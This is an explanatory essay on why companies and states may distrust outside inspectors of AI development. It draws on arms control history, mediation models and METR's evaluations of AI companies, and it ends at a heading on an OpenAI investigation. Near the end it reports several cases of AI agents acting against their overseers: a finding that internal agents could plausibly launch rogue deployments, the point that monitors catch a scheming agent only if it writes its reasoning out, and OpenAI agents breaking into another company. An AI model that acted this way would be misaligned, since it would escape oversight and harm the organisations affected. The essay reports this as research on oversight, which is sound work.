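# Whether Monitored Parties Trust Third-Party Inspectors of AI Development

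## What inspectors of AI development do and why they may be distrusted

Inspectors of AI development are outsiders who check how a company or country builds its most capable AI systems. They may check whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, whether it guards the model against theft, or whether a state is keeping to a limit it agreed with other states. An inspector can be a research organisation, an audit firm, a government agency or an international body. Inspection is part of what specialists call verification, the wider process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping agreed rules.

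Some AI companies already give outside evaluators access, and a few evaluators have worked inside a company over time ("embedded evaluators"). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually grant such access through privately negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Inspection between states under an AI treaty is still only a proposal. In both settings the inspected party can often refuse, and it may do so if it believes, even mistakenly, that the inspector serves a rival. Weapons inspectors have faced the same suspicion for decades, so much of the evidence on when parties accept inspection comes from arms control.

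### What there is to inspect

A developer trains a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current ability, by running thousands of specialised chips in data centres for months. The chips adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. The weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector can examine the hardware, the training run, the model, or the people and paperwork involved.

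*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to confirm that none of them leaves. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. A chip's rough location could also be checked without a visit by measuring how fast it responds to servers around the world, though someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires owners to switch off chips when the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors on site, or another approved mechanism, then keep checking that the chips stay off.

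Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, so Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, the inspector checks the register, and the two then work out whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. A forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours cannot have happened on those chips if the inspector can confirm permitted work for 7 million, but it could have if the inspector can confirm only 4 million. One way to check the register is to repeat part of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

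Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give three reasons why such tests are not enough. A developer may use other models privately, for example for cyberattacks or risky research. It may also recognise the tester and make the model behave well. Finally, the tester cannot learn a model's history from its answers. If a model helps with an attack, its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or someone may have removed them later through further training. An inspector therefore needs to know that the tested model is the one in use, and that no undeclared data centre holds another model.

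According to Brundage and colleagues, inspectors of companies can ask for much more than a working copy of the model, including the weights, the model's internal activity, versions without safety guardrails, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. They rank audits on four levels of assurance, from those that rely heavily on what the company supplies to those that can rule out serious deception. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Baker and colleagues point out that staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

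### What companies and states fear losing

A company's main fear is that inspection will expose its secrets to a competitor. Its weights, training data, algorithms and internal tools are expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and its security documents would help a thief steal them. An evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. A company could also break the law by being too open with an inspector, because privacy law restricts who may see some datasets and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information.

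A state's first concern about inspection is its own security. Baker and colleagues find that arms control methods have historically had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. States also fear being the only one to comply. A state that holds back its own AI industry while a rival cheats ends up weaker and still faces the dangers of the rival's systems. These fears give states a motive to demand inspection of others while resisting it at home, since greater access gives inspectors better evidence but also exposes more information to theft.

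An AI treaty would often subject governments and companies to the same inspections, because private companies own many of the data centres and models it would cover. A government that accepted inspection would have to make those companies give inspectors access. A single visit by a foreign inspector could therefore threaten both a firm's market position and a country's military position.

### Competence, impartiality and secrecy

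An inspected party has to believe that an inspector is competent, is impartial and will keep secrets. General inspection standards in fields far from AI address the same concerns. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2026), requires competence, impartiality and consistent operation of bodies that inspect anything from materials to industrial plants. The draft of that standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment*, lists confidentiality next to impartiality among its general requirements.

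An inspector can have any two of competence, impartiality and the ability to keep secrets, but lack the third. Suppose a state has promised that a laboratory in its territory will train no model above a certain size, and a neighbouring state wants to check. A veteran engineer from the neighbour's leading AI company could read the training logs correctly and might keep them confidential, but owns shares in the laboratory's competitor. A career diplomat from an uninvolved country has no stake in the result and a long record of discretion, but would not notice a falsified log. A machine learning professor from that same country is impartial and would notice the falsified log, but keeps notes on a laptop that a foreign intelligence service has already hacked.

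AI inspectors who are both competent and impartial are hard to find. Many people with the right expertise hold equity in the companies that need inspecting, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor own no direct stake in the company under audit and that other team members disclose theirs. Pay also makes inspectors harder to recruit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

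Such independence rules mostly protect the public from auditors who are too friendly to the company. The inspected party worries instead that the inspector is too friendly to someone else. It cannot observe impartiality directly, so it must rely on signs such as the inspector's nationality, employer and funding. Perceived neutrality is the inspected party's belief that the inspector favours no rival, whether or not this is true.

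Whether inspectors can keep secrets depends partly on their character and partly on the security of their equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a formal regime against unauthorised disclosure of confidential information it learns through inspections. Such rules bind the inspectors but do less to stop an outsider from hacking their computers. An inspected party may refuse an inspection because of that risk, even if it thinks well of every inspector.

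### Convincing the other side as well

A finding is of little use unless it convinces both the inspected party and whoever wanted the inspection, which may be a rival state, or a company's customers, insurers, regulators and the wider public. Brundage and colleagues want access "deep enough to assure auditors and other stakeholders, secure enough to reassure auditees". But a measure that reassures one of these groups can alarm the other.

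A company that picks its own evaluator can pick one it trusts with its secrets, but outsiders may then suspect that it picked a lenient one, with some reason, since letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Redacting confidential material from a report before publication also protects the company but leaves readers guessing at what is missing. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company cannot observe, so that it cannot prepare a model for the tests. This makes the results more credible to outsiders, but the company must then trust the evaluator with its most valuable asset without seeing how it is used.

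Rival states have the same difficulty trusting monitoring hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chips could give the fullest record of what those chips did, but the side that relies on the record may distrust the supplier. A state can avoid that problem by using its own intelligence services, but third parties can hardly check what they report, and the inspected state will see their work as hostile. Baker and colleagues also consider monitoring devices that both sides vet before installation, but these still pose unsolved technical and security problems.

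### Consent, designation and managed access

Consent to access is the inspected party's agreement to let inspectors in. A state can give it once, by joining a treaty, or separately for each visit, and a company normally gives it by contract. Many arrangements combine one-time consent with consent for particular visits. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, for example, inspectors make routine visits to places fixed in advance, but they need the state's further agreement to go beyond those places in a special inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason.

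Designation is the procedure by which an inspected state accepts or rejects named inspectors, which lets it keep out a person it distrusts. Under the nuclear procedure described in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency's head appoints an inspector and its board approves the choice. The agency then proposes the inspector to each state concerned and completes the designation if the state agrees. Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty's secretariat sends every member state the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it without giving a reason, and anyone it does not refuse is accepted. The state can also object later to an inspector it has already accepted, with effect after another 30 days. Once it has received notice of a particular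 inspection, however, it cannot strike anyone from that team, so it cannot use this right to stop the visit.

Part X of the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has a separate rule for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one member can request when it suspects another of cheating. Nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot serve on the inspection team. This removes the most visible sign of partiality, but it does not prove that the other inspectors are neutral. The accused state may still see some of their home countries as friends of its accuser.

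Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The UK government, in its account of joint trials with Norway, describes it as people without security clearance entering sensitive facilities under an agreed procedure. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* applies the same condition to secrecy in general, letting states protect what they like provided they still demonstrate compliance. In the nearest equivalents in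 AI auditing, a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on company premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement or on devices that the company monitors.

### Who inspects under arms control treaties

The fullest count of who does the inspecting comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and sorted the inspectors into three models:

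- **Party-on-party:** the states inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.
- **Agreement-established:** the treaty creates a new organisation, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.
- **Delegated:** the treaty hands the work to the staff of an organisation that already exists.

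Party-on-party inspection is the most common model overall, and bilateral treaties use it 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors, from a new or existing body, 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two explanations. Two states can manage mutual visits, but hundreds of such arrangements would be very hard to coordinate, and states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. They recommend a new international inspectorate for AI. Their figures fit the coordination explanation well. The neutrality explanation is plausible, but a count of treaty clauses cannot test it, because the clauses record what states agreed to and not whom they trusted. For example, the Soviet Union did not have to think the American inspectors at Votkinsk were impartial, because it had its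 own inspectors in Utah.

A second study of the database, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The top three were treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia: START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and the intermediate-range missile treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth at 48.82, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of the other.

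Neutral inspectors may matter more than these two studies suggest. Inspector independence is one of the six components of the score, but Wan and colleagues chose to give more weight to the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, automatic triggers and coverage of a weapon's life cycle, so a treaty could rank high with no independent inspectors. Both studies also cover only agreements that states concluded, so their figures leave out negotiations that collapsed because one side would not accept the other's inspectors, or anyone's.

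## Why a party may refuse even an honest inspector

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses that a rival can exploit. It finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side in to look. An honest inspector does not remove the danger of exposing weaknesses, since accurate information is what an attacker needs.

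### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B, that dispute some territory or other good. In each round, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of the disputed good. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring by A, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons, which costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. If the investment succeeds, both states learn of it immediately. A detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B is open to monitoring.

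Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A may respond with an arms race or war. A deal avoids those costs, and A can use part of the saving to reward B for complying. Leaving aside the discount on future rounds, B has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the largest reward A can offer, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after getting caught. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As an invented example, let S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1. A must detect at least 17% of unfinished attempts if a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each round, and at least 44% if the chance is 20%.

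If A's own satellites and spies cannot reach the required level, B has to open up. In the model, the two sides always reach a deal if A learns nothing from the access except whether B is complying. However tempting cheating is, B can offer enough access to make it pointless. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base, and A cannot commit to ignoring what they learn.

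Openness therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. B reaches the upper limit when what A could get by turning on an exposed B and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming add up to more than the two states have to share. Beyond that point, no division satisfies both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no inspection regime will work.

The gap between the limits depends on what the agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, with a ban on building that material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants. Weapon assembly could happen at many military bases and is easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to see far more. The gap also depends on the inspected state, because the same inspection rights can be more dangerous for one party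 than for another. Inspections reveal little about a country with a free press where civilian firms run the relevant sites, but a lot about a country where the army runs them and the government hides corruption or dissent.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed weaknesses in its own forces. The powers limited battleships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission, but failed to limit arms where they needed inspectors, which fits the theory well. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off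 caused.

### Which technologies states have agreed to limit

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The speed of conversion matters too, as does any difference in how states develop and deploy the two versions.
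- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see is more likely to reveal other sensitive information when integration is high. For example, an inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed models might also learn how many military drones the factory could make in wartime and how its commercial power systems work.

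Vaynman and Volpe built a dataset of every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They collected candidates from earlier studies and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They found 24 technologies. Because some of these changed character over time, the dataset contains 29 episodes, each with a high or low score on both variables and a case study of what states tried to agree on.

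| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements on space weapons before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Agreements in every episode, three of them imposed on defeated powers; most others relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Intrusive inspection of nuclear and chemical technology; a narrow agreement on early biological weapons; none on the other three |
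| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol |

*Dual Use Deception* counts 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. However, Vaynman and Volpe did both the scoring and the judging, and some of their calls are debatable. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them. But they record no failed attempts to reach one, as they do for cyber weapons and drones, so states may never have wanted a limit.

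Space weapons are more convincing evidence, because the technology changed while the main negotiating states stayed the same. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit and had no verification provisions. American officials believed they could use their own intelligence to tell a harmless satellite from an armed one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces were coming to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The two governments signed missile treaties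 in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain the failures.

Civil and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. States accepted inspectors anyway, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to nuclear technology's isolation from other military and economic activity. In private talks with the United States in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They did not raise concerns about secrets outside the civil nuclear industry, and they saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. West Germany could accept inspectors it suspected of serving a rival because they could learn little about anything outside its civil nuclear industry.

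### Where AI computing falls

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset does not cover AI computing, because they excluded components such as microprocessors. They expected most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, is somewhat less pessimistic and places the computing behind frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a large building with a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so monitors have something to look for. But one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Anyone who measures its workload may also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work.

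AI computing clearly scores high on integration. Its distinguishability depends more on what an agreement forbids. If the agreement bans military uses, distinguishability is low, because the chips look the same whatever they compute. If it limits the size of training runs for any purpose, inspectors only need to measure a quantity, and the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe might let them do so. Such a limit would make AI more like aircraft and warships, which states have limited while restricting inspectors or doing without them. States could also lower the integration of the inspected sites by moving military work to separate data centres. They would then have to decide whether inspectors may enter those as well, and any exempt site would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden run.

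### Leaks, exposure and loss

Coe and Vaynman treat whatever monitoring reveals as available to the rival. A third-party inspector might keep some of it back, so the inspected party must also judge how likely a leak is. The following inequality is only an illustration and does not come from any of these works. A party accepts inspection when

b > q × f × L

Here b is the party's gain from accepting, q is the chance that the inspector passes on what it sees, f is the share of the party's secrets that the inspection exposes, and L is the loss if a rival learned all of them.

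Suppose b = 10 and L = 100. If the inspection exposes everything, f is 1 and the party accepts only if q is below 0.10. If covered equipment and closed rooms reduce f to 0.2, the party accepts if q is below 0.50. But inspectors who see less also miss more violations, which makes the agreement less valuable. If b falls to 4 as a result, q must be below 0.20. This limit is still higher than with full exposure, but the drop in b has removed much of the gain from hiding things.

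The party has to estimate q for itself, allowing for hackers as well as spies. Even a very high q does not rule out inspection. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, and that both sides quietly accepted this. If q is 1, a party with the numbers above accepts only if f is below 0.10, so inspection by a known rival can work if access is limited tightly enough.

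For some parties, b is too small for the choice of inspector to matter. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that adversaries must first be open to a deal in principle. Daley doubts that a country would want even a system of mutual warning about AI if it expected its lead to bring lasting dominance.

### Filterability

Limits on access cannot protect secret information that inspectors need to verify compliance. Vaynman gives the example of states that must reveal where their bases are so that others can check them for a banned weapon, which also gives their rivals a list of targets. Similarly, an AI agreement that required a count of chips would reveal how much computing power a state has.

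Other secrets are easier to protect, and for these Vaynman stresses "demonstrable control", which means that the parties can limit what a monitoring tool collects and the monitored state can see that the limit holds. This can be awkward for the monitoring state, which may have to explain how its equipment works. Vaynman also expects better satellites and other tools that need no consent to make agreements more likely, and better concealment to make them less likely because inspectors then need more access.

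Daley makes demonstrable control a design requirement for AI agreements and calls it filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from the party's other secrets, both technically and institutionally. The inspected party must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by the inspectors to ignore everything else would not meet this requirement. Chips that use cryptography to report on their use without revealing training details might meet it, but Daley considers it unproven that any such system would withstand a hostile state.

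Even a well-filtered report may reveal more than it seems to. Daley warns that summary figures on chip use over time could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. An analyst who combined this information with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications might work out when to expect the next model. Better AI makes such inferences easier, just as it makes forbidden training runs easier to detect. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again years later with stronger systems.

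In the illustration above, this means that f can rise after the inspectors leave. If b is 4 and later analysis raises f from 0.2 to 0.5, q must be below 0.08, which is stricter than the limit with no filtering. An inspected party would therefore have good reason to insist that inspectors collect little data and delete what they collect. But less data leaves more doubt about compliance, and governments must decide how much doubt to accept, as they did when they argued over the number of inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks.

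### When the parties believe a go-between

The inequality leaves out whether the other side will believe the inspector's report. Andrew Kydd has studied the same problem for mediators. In his models, a mediator's statements are "cheap talk", meaning the mediator loses nothing by making them, so a listener has to consider whether the mediator would gain by lying.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a mediator who knows something about one side's willingness to fight. Player 1 is satisfied with the current situation but can offer a concession, and player 2 may or may not be ready to fight for one. If the mediator reports that player 2 will probably back down, player 1 offers less, and war becomes more likely. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war will therefore always say that player 2 is ready to fight, and so will a mediator who favours player 2, so player 1 learns nothing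 from either one's warning. Player 1 can believe only a mediator who favours player 1, because that mediator would not recommend an unnecessary concession.

The bias must also be of the right strength. On Kydd's scale, 0 means the mediator does not care who gets what, and 1 means it cares about the division as much as player 1 does. Under Kydd's formulas, with the paper's example values, the mediator is credible if its bias is between about 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator below that range would exaggerate the danger to keep the peace. A mediator above it would play the danger down, because it wants player 1 to take a harder line than player 1 would choose.

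Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentines did not believe it. In 1999 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned that a ground invasion was a serious possibility. Kydd acknowledges a competing account in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

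Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, asks when a mediator can convince two parties that they can trust each other. Both would gain from cooperating, but either might prefer to exploit the other. The mediator has some evidence about each party and reports privately to the other. If the mediator only wants a deal, it will vouch for anyone. If it favours one party, it will vouch for that party even when the evidence is bad, so the other party should ignore what it says. In a single encounter, both parties can believe the mediator only if it would rather have no deal than see either of them exploited.

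*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) gives three conditions for a mediator to build trust: the mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome, and not be too averse to conflict. Reputation can make up for limited bias or indifference. In the repeated version of the 2005 model, the parties never rehire a mediator who vouched for someone who then cheated.

Kydd's two results are compatible because the mediators do different jobs. A mediator who urges one side to concede needs to be partial to that side, while one who vouches for each side to the other needs to be impartial, in the sense of wanting neither side to suffer.

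### How far inspection resembles mediation

Inspection is closer to the second job, since inspectors usually report on whether a party keeps its promises rather than on its willingness to fight. If Kydd's reasoning carries over, a neutral inspectorate that mainly wanted its treaty to survive would not be credible, because it would have a motive to overlook violations. An accuser could believe an inspector who favours the accuser, but the inspected party would distrust that inspector. This may help explain why two rival states so often inspect each other directly, since each then gets its reports from its own people.

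Concern for its reputation can also make an inspector too cautious. In Kydd's repeated model, a mediator is certain to keep its job if it calls both parties untrustworthy, because it has then vouched for nobody. An inspectorate with this concern might similarly prefer to say that it could not rule out a violation. A compliant party would then have exposed its secrets without getting a clean report.

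Kydd's mediators can offer only their word, while inspectors can produce samples, photographs and logs that others can check. The more of this evidence an inspector publishes, the less its sympathies matter, but publication also exposes more secrets. Kydd's mediators have their information from the start, so nobody has to let them into a laboratory. Neither model includes the risk of a leak, which may be the inspected party's greatest worry. The models are therefore a better guide to whether the other side will believe a finding than to whether a party will let inspectors in.

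Oestman and Wilson (*The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, 2023) applied Kydd's second argument to monitors in a laboratory experiment with 144 participants. They divided people into two groups and created hostility by letting each group destroy the other's lottery tickets. Members of opposite groups then played a trust game in which one player could send money, which was tripled, and the other could return some of it. Half the time an accident destroyed some or all of the returned money, so a player who sent back little could blame bad luck. An unbiased computer monitor always reported truthfully whether an accident had happened. A biased one gave false reports half the time, in favor of the player returning the money.

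People sent more money under the unbiased monitor than under the biased one and returned a larger share of it, but neither difference in averages was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.06). Even the biased monitor led people to return significantly more than with no monitor. The experiment mildly supports the case for impartial monitors. But participants knew how often the biased monitor lied and had no secrets it could leak, whereas a real inspected party has to guess at an inspector's bias and may have a great deal to hide.

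*Knowing When to Be An Honest Broker*, a 2004 conference paper, examined seventeen cases in which outsiders supported a peace settlement after a civil war. It found substantial support for the idea that the value of impartiality depends partly on whether the outsider provides information or enforces the settlement. An inspectorate that only reports may therefore need to be more neutral than a state that has promised to punish violations.

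Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues describe another source of credibility in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*. They argue that democratic mediators risk more by deceiving the parties, because a free press is more likely to expose them. The same could apply to inspectors who might leak secrets. A party that cannot tell where an inspector's sympathies lie may still be able to judge what the inspector would lose if the party discovered a leak.

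## One evaluator inside competing AI companies

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for companies that compete with one another. It needs each of them to keep giving it access, so it would lose a great deal if a company caught it leaking secrets. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models since March 2023, all done in partnership with the developer, and tests of Chinese models done without their developers' involvement. Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models.

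In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. That summer, OpenAI also let METR investigate how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into another company.

### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers on an evaluation know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and nobody else at METR can read the model's output. The researchers call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it.

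The policy also covers less obvious leaks. If an employee says that METR has no access to one company's new model but declines to comment on another's, the listener learns something about the second company. Staff must base any comments about developers on public information, and the policy warns them against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise handling mock questions.

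These rules limit what a careless or dishonest employee can reveal, but hackers are a separate problem. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a lot of METR's credit. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

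### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already tried vouching for evidence that the public could not see. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample test data, and let METR interview key employees. Anthropic also responded to a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's judgement, but METR could not publish the answers.

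Anthropic then asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors, but asked for a summary of one redacted passage about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. Anthropic added some detail in response. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's report, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is a good result for a review, but readers see only the problems that were left.

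The terms of later reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the text of Anthropic's internal risk report for August 2026. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive internal data. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic therefore had less control over this review, although it had revealed more for it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Scripps News'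 *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

### The Frontier Risk Report

For its study of four companies at once, METR asked whether AI agents at work inside them could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

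1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could leave the exercise without METR telling the public.
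4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. The draft was a notice and not a request for approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

Some of what METR needed was commercially sensitive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR used information about the models' architecture to establish that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This mattered because a company can catch a scheming agent by reading its reasoning only if the agent has to write it out. Competitors would value those architectural details for their own models, but METR could publish its conclusion without them. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, and stated that they had not deliberately trained the models'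 reasoning to look readable.

The procedure protected each company's secrets from three rivals as well as from the public. Those audiences are hard to separate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make private exchange difficult. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers this a reason to publish more, so that companies can copy each other's safety methods. A company that wants to keep its lead may draw the opposite conclusion.

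Silent exit also protected the companies by letting each one read METR's private findings before deciding whether the public would learn that it had taken part. A company still had to trust METR's staff with what they had already seen, but it could learn their conclusions without risking a damaging public report.

This protection limited what readers could learn. If five companies had started and the one with the weakest monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public would have seen a report on the other four, with no sign that a fifth had taken part. Nothing indicates that this happened, but because companies could leave silently, readers cannot rule it out. Silent exit also leaves no room for the adverse conclusions that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw when access is withheld.

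METR acknowledges several other limits. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader could therefore learn that monitoring systems varied in quality but would struggle to tell which company's was worst. METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices.

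METR still concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. METR did not need approval from any of the four companies to publish this report, although it had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation under some earlier arrangements.

It is harder to tell which companies declined to take part. Besides the four participants, METR's *Updates* mentions four companies with published policies on the risks of frontier AI: Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. None appears to have given a public reason for its absence, and METR may not have invited them all. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models, and METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. Amazon's may have been a different pilot, so this does not show that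 it joined this exercise and left.

### The investigation at OpenAI

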